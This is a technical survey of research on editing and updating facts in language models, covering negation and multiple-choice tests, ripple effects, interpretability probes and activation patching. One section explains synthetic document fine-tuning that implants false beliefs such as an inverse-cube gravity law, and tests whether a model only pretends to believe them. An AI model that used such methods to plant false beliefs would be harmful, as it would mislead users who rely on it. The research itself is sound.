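Models may also respond to "not" without changing their answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a", each with two candidate answers. Llama-3.1 gave the right candidate the higher score on 95% of the plain prompts and 51% of the negated ones. Adding the negation moved the relative scores in the right direction in 97% of pairs, but the shift was often too small to change which candidate scored higher.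 Liu and colleagues overlook this possibility when they infer from similar outputs that "is" and "is not" have little influence on an edited model.

Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, tested an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the models that Liu and colleagues edited. They gave it some background information, a question and an answer, and asked whether the answer was faithful to the information. Its accuracy was 76.5% on the original answers but 55.3% after the researchers inserted "not" and reversed the correct labels. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

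A model can get a negated question wrong because it mishandles negation or because it never knew the fact. Kim, Koo and Lim, in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, argue that testing negation separately from the plain question can't distinguish these two causes. Yoon and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only cases where the model answered the plain question correctly. Liu and colleagues count every edit, which makes little difference when efficacy is 98% but a large difference when it is 10.8%.

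### Judging the new fact true or false

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues turned each edited fact into a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and told the model to act as a strict fact-checker and reply "True" or "False". After MEMIT edits, Llama-3 answered "True" to 61–65% of the new statements on three datasets and 33% on MQuAKE. Qwen did so for 49% on ZsRE, 37% on Multi-CounterFact, and about 14% on the other two. These rates were mostly far below efficacy, although Llama-3 edited with AlphaEdit showed no drop on Wiki-CounterFact (65.4% efficacy, 65.8% answered "True").

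This test has a better baseline than the negation test. Liu and colleagues left out statements that the unedited model labelled neither true nor false, and those it labelled true both before and after the edit. The unedited model had therefore labelled nearly all the remaining statements false. On Llama-3, the edits changed the label to true in well over half of cases on most datasets, although no edit had trained the model to output "True". A simple link between a name and a word would not obviously produce this change, so the result is some evidence against the shortcut explanation.

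The filter slightly lowers the scores because it drops statements the model calls true both before and after the edit, but keeps those it calls true before and false after. Suppose the unedited model calls 20 of 100 statements true, and the edited model calls 15 of those 20 and 52 of the other 80 true. The filter removes the 15 but keeps the remaining 5 of the 20, so the score is 52 out of 85, or 61%. Removing all 20 would give 52 out of 80, or 65%.

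A more serious weakness is that "True" is always the right answer. If editing made a model say "True" to everything, it would score 100%. This might explain why Qwen edited with EMMET produced the new MQuAKE answer for only 38.2% of prompts but accepted 74.1% of the new statements. Asking about the old fact as well ("The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French") would have tested this, because the edited model should now answer "False".

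### Choosing between the old and new answers

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask the edited model to choose between its answer from before the edit and the edit's target answer, sometimes with "uncertain" as a third option. They call this test a *self-assessment multiple-choice question*. They call it *surface compliance* when a model writes the target answer unaided but does not choose it from the options.

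They used 1,000 ZsRE questions and tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three editors: AlphaEdit, UltraEdit (which Gu and Huang helped to develop) and RLEdit, which uses reinforcement learning to learn how to change the weights. They also calculated a *likelihood margin*, the logarithm of the new answer's probability minus that of the old answer, both measured in the edited model. The main results were:

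| Model | New answer under teacher forcing (%) | New answer written unaided (%) | Likelihood margin | New answer chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7 | 18.1 | not given | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 14.40 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 8.17 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 2.95 | 37.3 |

RLEdit shows the largest gap. If the logarithms are natural, a margin of 8.17 means the new answer was typically about 3,500 times as probable as the old one. The model produced the new answer unaided 72.5% of the time but chose it only 41.9% of the time. The margin can also mislead because it sums log probabilities over the words of each answer, so a long old answer can score lower than a short new one largely because of its length. Without a margin for the unedited model, it is impossible to tell how much each edit changed it.

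The margins were quite different on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where UltraEdit's was −7.28. The old answer therefore typically remained much more probable than the new one, even though the edits scored 74.2% under teacher forcing. Here the margin agrees with unaided writing, where the model gave the new answer only 23.3% of the time.

Gu and colleagues interpret surface compliance as a sign that the editor has changed what the model says without overwriting its "internal beliefs". But choosing a multiple-choice option is also an output. If a model writes one answer and selects another, its answers depend on the format, but the mismatch doesn't establish which answer it has stored. The old fact may have survived the edit. The new fact may also be stored in a way that lets the model use it when writing an answer but not when choosing an option, or the editing may have damaged the model's ability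 to answer multiple-choice questions.

The unedited model provides a baseline for disagreement between formats. Given a choice between its own earlier answer and one other option, it chose the other option 33.7% of the time. Gu and colleagues tried to keep only firmly held answers. They had the model write a passage supporting each answer, showed it that passage, and kept the answer if the model repeated it. This is a weak check, since the model can copy the answer from the passage. In one of their examples, the model answered "Aubert" when asked who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, and its supporting passage describes 14 Irene as a radioactive isotope. That answer looks like a guess rather than a belief that an edit would need to overwrite.

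The options also put the old answer in the prompt, and in the CHED experiments edits failed more often when the context pointed to the old answer. Some surface compliance in multiple-choice tests may come from the same sensitivity to context.

Language models can favour an option because of its position, so Gu and colleagues varied the order. Over three versions of the prompt, the unedited model chose the new answer 38.4% of the time when it came second and 40.7% when it came first. The order made little difference on average. With an "uncertain" option added, the figures rose to 51.3% and 50.0%. Adding an option should not make the model choose an existing one more often, so either the wording had a large effect or the percentages leave out uncertain replies.

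Gu and colleagues did not report this check for the edited models. Their printed template always puts the old answer first, so an edit that made a model favour option A would look like a return to the old fact. The paper is also inconsistent about RLEdit and UltraEdit. According to the text, both editors made the model choose the new answer less often than the unedited model did, but in the results table both made it do so slightly more often. The two editors probably had little effect on multiple-choice answers, but the exact size is uncertain.

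### Adding evidence to the question

A deployed model often has documents in its context, so Gu and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice test with four kinds of passage. One was about something unrelated, one supported the old answer, one supported the new answer, and one supported a third answer that was not among the options. The share of questions for which the model chose the new answer (%) was:

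| Model | No passage | Unrelated | Supports old answer | Supports new answer | Supports a third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.7 | 17.6 | 14.0 | 88.5 | 31.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 69.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 | 53.6 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 21.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 | 36.6 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 88.9 | 30.1 |

In this format, the unedited model scored higher when given a passage supporting the new answer (88.5%) than any edited model did without a passage (79.4% at best). The negation experiment did not compare editing with putting the information in the prompt.

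Gu and colleagues conclude that editing makes models more sensitive to context, even when the edit fails. The results with unrelated passages weaken that conclusion for two of the editors. With RLEdit, a passage supporting the old answer lowered the new answer's share by 26 points, but an unrelated passage lowered it by 20. Only the remaining 6 points can reflect the passage's content. The same calculation gives 5.5 points for UltraEdit and 3.6 for the unedited model, so editing made only a small difference.

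By the multiple-choice test, AlphaEdit is the only editor that changed the model's memory, yet a short passage supporting the old answer reversed almost all of the edited model's choices. Adding such a passage lowered its score by 73.5 points, to below that of the unedited model, while an unrelated passage lowered it by 10.

Editing may also change how a model uses evidence about facts that nobody edited. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that a model can become much worse at distinguishing documents it should rely on from those it shouldn't, while its multiple-choice accuracy stays the same. The model's response to documents varies less across facts and contexts, so the average response doesn't show the damage. The usual locality score would miss it too, because its questions come without documents.

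### Editing the same fact again

Facts can change more than once, so Gu and colleagues edited the same 1,000 facts three times. The first round installed the correct answers, the second replaced them with false ones, and the third restored the correct ones. Without any passage, models chose the current round's target at these rates (%):

| Editor | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
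| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

The targets in the second round were false answers, and Gu and colleagues do not report how often the unedited model would have chosen them. If it would almost never have done so, the low score of 8% might be an improvement over the unedited model.

The first and third rounds are easier to compare because they share the same targets. None of the editors regained its first-round score, which Gu and colleagues attribute to lasting traces of the conflicting edits. However, the models had also undergone 3,000 edits by then, compared with 1,000 after the first round, and AlphaEdit's results on general benchmarks worsen as edits accumulate, whether or not they conflict. Replacing the second round with 1,000 edits to unrelated facts would separate the two explanations. For UltraEdit there is little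 to explain, since its first-round score was only 3.6 points above the unedited model's.

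## Testing whether a new fact is used in reasoning and survives challenge

Questions that negate an edited fact, or ask whether it is true, name its subject and ask about the edited property. A model could learn to answer several of them without connecting the new fact to anything else. The right answer to an *indirect question* depends on the new fact, but the question doesn't ask for that fact. For example, if a shop moves from Leeds to York, a model that has learned this should stop recommending it to someone who asks where to shop in Leeds, even though the question never mentions the shop.

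Answering an indirect question correctly is stronger evidence that a model uses a new fact than repeating the fact is. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have the fact but be unable to do the reasoning. Some researchers also challenge the model's answers, because models can use a new fact in one reply and abandon it in the next when a user objects.

### The ripple effects of an edit

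In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues introduced RippleEdits, which tests six kinds of consequence. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Type | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe has Prince as a sibling |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
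| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson, his full name, has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still his sibling |
| Relation specificity | His mother is the same person as before |

Only the first three require the model to infer something from the new fact. The last two check that other facts stay the same.

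Cohen and colleagues compared weight editing with a much simpler method, which puts the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". They scored only edits that had succeeded on the direct question, and only test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. For false edits about well-known subjects, LLaMA 7B had these accuracies (%):

| Type | ROME | Fact in the prompt |
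|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 20.6 | 78.0 |
| Average | 49.4 | 81.3 |

The average overstates how well ROME spreads a fact to its consequences. On the three types that need inference, ROME averages 25%, compared with 70% for the prompt. The prompt also did better on the other two sets of edits. It averaged about 83% on both, while ROME averaged 61% on recent real facts and 49% on false edits about randomly chosen subjects. With GPT-NeoX, however, ROME was slightly ahead on recent facts, at 71.4% to 69.9%.

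When ROME failed, the model usually declined to answer or made a new error rather than returning to its old answer. Cohen and colleagues read 200 of these failures from LLaMA and found that the model had declined to answer in 45%, given its original answer in 20.5%, and written something wrong or unrelated in the rest. The relation specificity score also suggests damage. The model had answered every question in that test correctly before the edit, and the right answers had not changed, but it got about four in five wrong afterwards.

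Later work found the same gap between repeating and using a fact when models learn from news articles instead of single edits. Models trained on tens of thousands of documents about one fact did use it in indirect tasks, though less reliably if the fact was highly implausible.

### Learning from news about invented changes

In *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) built a test called the Knowledge Update Playground. They had GPT-4o invent one plausible change for each of 1,000 entities, including people, companies and events, then write five news articles about each change. In one example, the Edinburgh International Science Festival ends all private sponsorship. They kept a change only if the models they tested classified the old fact as true and the new one as false. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on these articles, mixed with about 48 real articles per entity.

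Li and Goyal compared three ways of training. The simplest continues the model's original training, now using the new articles. The second adds rewrites of the invented articles in other styles, such as Reddit posts and podcast transcripts. Their own method, *memory conditioned training*, precedes each article with a passage the model wrote earlier about the entity, so that the model learns the new information alongside what it already knew.

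The direct test asks the model to pick the new fact from four options, which in a harder version include the old fact. The indirect test has 60 handwritten questions that ask for a list and do not name the entity, such as "What events does Baillie Gifford still sponsor?" A model that lists the science festival is relying on the old fact. In the results below, each model wrote down what it could recall before answering (%, Llama / Mistral):

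| Training | Direct: new fact chosen, old fact not offered | Direct: new fact chosen, old fact offered | Indirect: reply reflects new fact | Indirect: reply reflects old fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 / 26.4 | 3.3 / 2.7 | not given | not given |
| Plain | 41.5 / 34.5 | 17.3 / 4.2 | 0.5 / 1.1 | 84.8 / 80.2 |
| With rewritten articles | 41.1 / 58.9 | 19.7 / 40.4 | 0.3 / 3.0 | 77.7 / 80.3 |
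| Memory conditioned | 60.7 / 71.0 | 45.1 / 34.5 | 0.8 / 1.8 | 83.2 / 78.5 |

The training methods' scores differ widely on the direct test but hardly at all on the indirect one. Li and Goyal wrote the indirect questions only about entities for which both models had passed the direct test, so the models could at least recognise these updates. But recognition is weak evidence of learning. Of 100 sampled recollections that preceded correct choices, a quarter only repeated the options, and only 35% contained no invented details.

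The scores of 3% or less for the new fact understate how well the models did, because a correct list of Baillie Gifford's events can leave out the festival, and such a reply counts as reflecting neither fact. The share of replies that still relied on the old fact, about 80%, is more informative. Li and Goyal do not report this share for untrained models, so it is unclear whether training reduced it.

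### Is the fact unused, or is the reasoning too hard?

A model that wrongly lists the festival may have stored the update without using it. Or it may be unable to answer this kind of question from any fact, even one it learned long ago. Two controls help tell these explanations apart. The first is to ask the same form of question about old, well-known facts. The second is to put the new fact in the prompt of a model that has not had the update.

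Suppose three models each answer 20% of indirect questions correctly after an update. The controls can reveal three different problems (invented figures, % correct):

| Test | Update not used | Reasoning too hard | Model damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old facts, before the update | 85 | 25 | 85 |
| Old facts, after the update | 85 | 25 | 30 |
| New fact in the prompt, no update | 80 | 22 | 80 |
| New fact, after the update | 20 | 20 | 20 |

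The first model can do the reasoning but does not apply it to the new fact. The second could not have done much better with any update. The third could reason before the update but not after it. Detecting that loss requires running the control on old facts both before and after the update.

Li and Goyal ran the second control by putting the correct articles in the prompt, and 69.6% of replies reflected the new fact while 25.5% reflected the old one. The models could therefore do the reasoning for most questions. The trained models gave the old fact over 50 percentage points more often, which is evidence that they did not use what they had learned. The old-fact replies that remained with the articles in the prompt could reflect failed reasoning or a preference for memorised facts over the text provided. The filter in RippleEdits is an early form of the first control because it keeps only questions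 that the model could answer before the edit.

Neither control is perfect. A model may answer an indirect question about an old fact from memory because its training text stated the consequence. That would overstate its reasoning ability, so the best old facts are those whose consequences people rarely write down. Putting the new fact in the prompt also makes the task easier, because it names the entity that the model would otherwise have to think of. When Li and Goyal used a search tool to find the articles from the indirect question alone, only 16.8% of replies reflected the new fact. An implausible statement in the prompt can make the task harder if the model rejects it.

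Running both controls on each question, and counting only the questions where the model passes both, gives a cleaner measure. If a model passes both on 70 of 100 questions and answers 14 of those 70 correctly after the update, it used the new fact in 20% of the cases where it demonstrably could have. Finding out why a model doesn't use a fact it has memorised requires experiments on its internals.

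### Training on thousands of synthetic documents

*Synthetic document fine-tuning* teaches a model a fact through a large, varied collection of texts that treat it as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how far facts implanted this way behave like facts learned in ordinary training, a property they call *belief depth*. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, including its background and implications.
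2. Have a language model propose types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then ideas for each type. The model writes the documents, criticises them and revises them.
3. Fine-tune the target model on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts. Each synthetic document begins with a tag that the training loss ignores, which makes the model less likely to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

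The documents for one fact come to about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to generate. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B:

| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until age three or four |
| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
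| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

They compared the result with prompting and weight editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and used the best. For weight editing, they split the description into single-sentence claims and applied them with AlphaEdit.

### Using the implanted fact

One of the egregious false facts is that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether a model used it, Slocum and colleagues asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. A judge model decided whether each reply better fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous replies.

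Fine-tuned and prompted models both used the implanted facts in all three kinds of task, though less reliably when the fact was egregious. AlphaEdit mostly failed, and making more edits per claim did not consistently help. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because it replaces one short answer with another and was not designed to implant a detailed story.

Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. Greater variety made little difference to performance on direct questions but greatly improved it on indirect ones, so a model trained on paraphrases learned to repeat the fact about as well but not to use it as widely.

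This may partly explain Li and Goyal's much worse results, since they wrote only five original articles about each change. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, models typically began to give answers that fit the false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Li and Goyal's results could also be worse because they put 1,000 changes into each model, used smaller models, and asked questions that required the model to recall the entity without being given it.

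A model can also succeed on indirect questions because it brings up the new fact too often. Even with the tag and the ordinary web texts, fine-tuned models mentioned the subject of the implanted fact somewhat more than the original model, including in conversations only distantly related to it. A test of whether a model uses the fact therefore also needs questions to which the fact is irrelevant, and the answers to these provide a form of locality score.

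### Arguing with the model

Slocum and colleagues next challenged the models in several ways. One system prompt said that the model's recent training had included something false, and instructed it to answer from common sense and first principles. This reduced the use of the false facts only slightly in the fine-tuned models but substantially in the prompted models. When asked about a 2022 abortion referendum in Kansas, the fine-tuned model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected it.

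The test itself partly produces this contrast, because a prompted model has the false fact only as text and the challenge is an instruction to set aside what it was taught. A debate is a fairer comparison. Over four turns, a second model pointed out contradictions and argued for the truth. The fine-tuned models kept most of the false facts and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent, while the prompted models often gave in.

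A new fact could hold up in one test and fail in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a passage.

A model could pass many of these tests by pretending to believe the new fact. To check this, Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend that each false fact was true. It scored well on open questions and multiple choice, but poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. In scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm, it also abandoned the subtle facts and the pre-cutoff events much more readily than the fine-tuned models did. These results suggest that the fine-tuned models were not simply pretending, but they don't rule out a more persistent kind of pretence produced by the training.

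Longer reasoning did not weaken the implanted facts either. In tests with Qwen3-32B and six of the facts, the model switched sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Documents weakened the facts more than arguments did. The fine-tuned models used the false facts substantially less when a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth. But for most kinds of fact, a search result supporting the false version moved the original model by a similar amount. The models were sensitive to authoritative text in general, so the reversal does not show that the implanted facts were unusually fragile. Still, an agent with a successful update could revert after finding an outdated web page.

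### Comparing implanted facts with real knowledge

Because behaviour can mislead, Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' activations with *probes*, which are simple classifiers that tell true statements from false ones. They trained a probe on 200 ordinary statements and applied it to the implanted facts. After either fine-tuning or prompting, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the original as false, except for the most egregious facts. The prompted models still gave way when challenged, so a fact that a probe classifies as true may not survive a challenge.

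A stricter test looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, then trained probes to separate true from false, testing each probe on a topic left out of its training. They included the true facts so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising synthetic training material. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

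A probe that flags an implanted fact may not be detecting disbelief. The synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and one probe seems to have relied partly on features related to how normal or unexpected something is.

### Plausible and implausible facts

The probability that the original model assigned to the false version, relative to the true one, predicted success fairly well, with an r² of nearly 0.6 on most measures. Some of this relationship reflects the starting point rather than the effect of training, because the analysis used the final score instead of the change, and the original model already favoured many of the false versions of events after its knowledge cutoff. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also reports that the method works inconsistently, especially with implausible facts.

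Less plausible facts also needed more varied training documents. One egregious fact was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment to mark code that reviewers skip. Cutting the distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the amount of training held constant, reduced the model's agreement with this fact from 80% to 50%. The more plausible facts were largely unaffected. Ordinary corrections, such as a change of sponsor or price, are closer to the plausible facts, so failures with the law of gravity are weak evidence about whether such corrections will work.

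### Acting on a fact without citing the prompt

A fact in the prompt is easy to change, while fine-tuning on synthetic documents requires a new training run for each fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the advantages of both methods. They fine-tuned a single model on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document came after a system prompt that stated its fact in a labelled slot. They then put a fact the model had never seen in the slot and asked questions that depended on it. For example, they put in the slot that New York City is Canada's capital and lies in the Himalayas, then asked how high above sea level Canada's capital is.

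The main score counts a reply only if it acts on the fact without citing the prompt as its source, in either the answer or the reasoning. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B scored 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. On some indirect tests, the trained model did almost as well as models trained separately on each fact, but it abandoned the fact more often than they did when a user twice insisted that reliable sources disagreed.

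The citation rule makes a large difference. A bigger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the new facts after training on at least 1,000, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. The first figure matters more to someone who only needs correct replies, and the second to researchers who want to know whether the model treats the fact as its own knowledge.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward replies that followed the fact without naming its source. On 25 facts from RippleEdits and 25 from FEVER, the resulting models scored between 0.74 and 1.00. But the reward criteria closely matched the scoring criteria, so the training could have taught the models to stop mentioning the prompt without changing how they treated the fact.

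## Experiments inside the model: locating, moving and transplanting stored facts

Behavioural tests can show that a model fails to use a new fact, but not where the failure happens. The fact might sit in layers where the rest of the computation can't pick it up, or a stronger signal might outweigh it. To find out, researchers can read the model's activations with a probe, or change them and see whether the answer changes.

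A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it, because a probe is a separate classifier and can pick up patterns that the model's later layers ignore. Only an intervention can show that the output depends on that information.

### Reading a state and changing it

*Activation patching* copies an internal state from one place or run into another to see whether the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, explains it with three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and token with the saved one. If the answer shifts to "Paris", the copied activation was enough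 to change it. If the answer stays "Rome", the activation may lack the relevant information, or other layers and tokens may have outweighed it.

Even when probes can read information accurately from a model's activations, editing those activations may have limited effect on what the model does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model gpt-oss-20b had to walk through a small grid, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before the model began to reason, probes correctly identified from its activations whether it was carrying the key in 100% of held-out cases, although this information was easy to find because the prompt stated it. The paper describes three failures in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way anyway. Editing the activations that the probes could read well had much less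 effect on the model's moves than editing the text of its reasoning.

Information can even become harder to decode as behaviour improves. Probes identified the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before it reasoned and 13.1% afterwards, but its moves fitted its estimated beliefs and preferences better after reasoning. However, the preference estimates were rough. Before reasoning, they predicted 29% of the model's moves, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions.

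### Answers that a probe ranks first but the model never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues measured how much more knowledge a probe can find in a model than the model expresses. For each question, they collected right and wrong answers. Their knowledge score is the share of all right-wrong pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. *External* scores rank answers by the model's output probabilities, and the *internal* score ranks them with a probe. The model has *hidden knowledge* if the internal score is clearly higher than every external score.

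One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B had two right candidates ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. It gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and its probabilities ranked the right answer higher in only three of the eight pairs. Scoring the answers by asking the model whether each was true ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight.

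The study tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe's score was on average 40% higher than the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The researchers also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the reference answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer the model produced. The figure was 7.2% when the researchers also required that no other correct wording appeared and that the reference answer had a probability below 0.01.

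The probe probably did not succeed just by recognising likely answers. It was trained with the model's top answer as the right example and a randomly sampled answer as the wrong one, which should, if anything, teach it to prefer probable answers. But luck may explain some cases, since a random ranking would put an added right answer above four wrong ones one time in five. "Perfect" knowledge here also means only that the probe ranked the answers correctly. It gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465 of being right, and "Volvo" 0.080.

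Gekhman and colleagues then used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers. Accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, and to 32.0% when they added the right answer to the candidates. The activations therefore contain information that the probe can use to choose better answers. The experiment did not test whether the model itself uses that information when it generates an answer.

### Causal tracing does not predict where an edit will work

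Meng and colleagues chose the layers for ROME partly with *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching that works as follows:

1. Run the model normally on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the subject's name. The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those activations carry.

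The score is the share of the lost probability that returns. If restoring one place raised the probability of "Seattle" back to 0.462, the score would be (0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 0.5.

Hase and colleagues compared these scores with edit success for 652 facts that GPT-J knew, editing each fact separately at nine layers. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing score and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%.

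ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but adding the tracing score raised the explained share by at most 3.2 percentage points. The increase was largest in tasks that closely imitated causal tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name.

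An edit can work in a layer that doesn't hold the fact because a large enough contribution from one layer can outweigh the contributions of several earlier or later layers. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to. Causal tracing finds where the model carries a fact as it runs, which may not be where an edit would work best.

Examining the edited model is more useful for testing an update than finding the old fact's origin. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) does this by comparing how much each component contributes to the new answer before and after an edit. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) uses patching on models that have learned two conflicting facts, copying activations from prompts without a conflict and measuring how far each component shifts the balance between the two answers.

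### Moving a memorised fact to another layer

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) call a model's failure to reason with a memorised fact the *Knowing–Using Gap*. They tried to close this gap by moving states around inside the model.

The researchers trained six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before training, the models could answer at most 6% of questions about these facts. One training question asks which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3), and another asks which drug targets IGFBP3 (Mecasermin). One type of test question requires chaining the two facts: "Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo?" A second type, called intersection, asks for the item that two facts have in common.

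Models use new facts less accurately than they recall them, and they learn to use them later. In small runs that taught Qwen-2.5-1.5B only the facts behind a single question, the model memorised the facts after an average of 10.9 passes through the training data. In the runs where it also learned to answer the chained question, that took an average of 16.9 passes. The difference is only a rough measure of the delay, because the second average excludes the runs that never succeeded. By the end, the model could answer 33% of the chained questions.

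Most forms of patching need one run that gives the right answer, to supply the state. *Self-patching* takes the state from the failed run itself:

1. Find the tokens of the first entity in the chained question, here "embryo".
2. Run the question and save the hidden state at those tokens after one layer, the source.
3. Run the same question again. At another layer, the target, overwrite the state at those tokens with the saved one.
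4. Let the model continue from there, and mark its answer.
5. Repeat for every pair of source and target layers.

The result is a map with one cell for each pair of source and target layers. Cells on the diagonal, where the two layers are the same, represent the unpatched model. A successful cell off the diagonal means the source layer held a state the model could have used if it had been available at the target layer.

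Dai and colleagues drew these maps repeatedly during training. Before the model memorised the facts, almost no patch helped. Around the time it memorised them, successful cells appeared away from the diagonal and then spread. These cells reached the diagonal in runs where the model learned to answer the chained question, but not in the others. At the point of memorisation, some patch already restored the answer in 73% of the successful Llama runs and 63% of the successful Qwen runs, while the unpatched models answered correctly in 12% and 5%.

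Patches worked best when they moved a state from an early or late layer into a middle one. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning stores new facts in the early and late layers, while the middle layers do the reasoning. Once the model has memorised its training answers, the loss is close to zero, so further training does little to move the facts elsewhere.

The main results come from models that learned 1,000 biomedical facts at once (%):

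| Model | Facts recalled | Chained questions | With the best patch | With a state from an unrelated question | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 44.0 | 15.0 | 13.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99.7 | 11.4 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 28.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 50.4 | 19.4 | 39.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 99.3 | 12.6 | 40.4 | 20.7 | not given |

Across all six models and both databases, the best patch multiplied accuracy on chained questions by 2.2 to 6.2. Intersection questions were easier even without a patch. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 77.4% of the biomedical ones correctly on its own and 95.6% with the best patch.

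### Choosing the patch with the answer in hand

The "best" patch is chosen separately for each question. A question counts as recovered if any pair of layers produces the right answer, so the researchers need to know the answer to pick the pair. Qwen-2.5-3B has 36 layers, which gives 1,260 ordered pairs of different layers. If each patch had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the right answer by accident, at least one of 1,260 independent attempts would succeed 12% of the time. Neighbouring layers hold similar states, so the attempts are far from independent and the true inflation is probably smaller. Dai and colleagues describe the result as a diagnostic upper bound.

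The main control for accidental success copies in the state from an unrelated question. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with 38 for the model's own state. However, the control copied each state only into the layer it came from, which for the 36-layer model means 36 attempts per question instead of 1,296. A fair comparison would give the unrelated state the same number of attempts.

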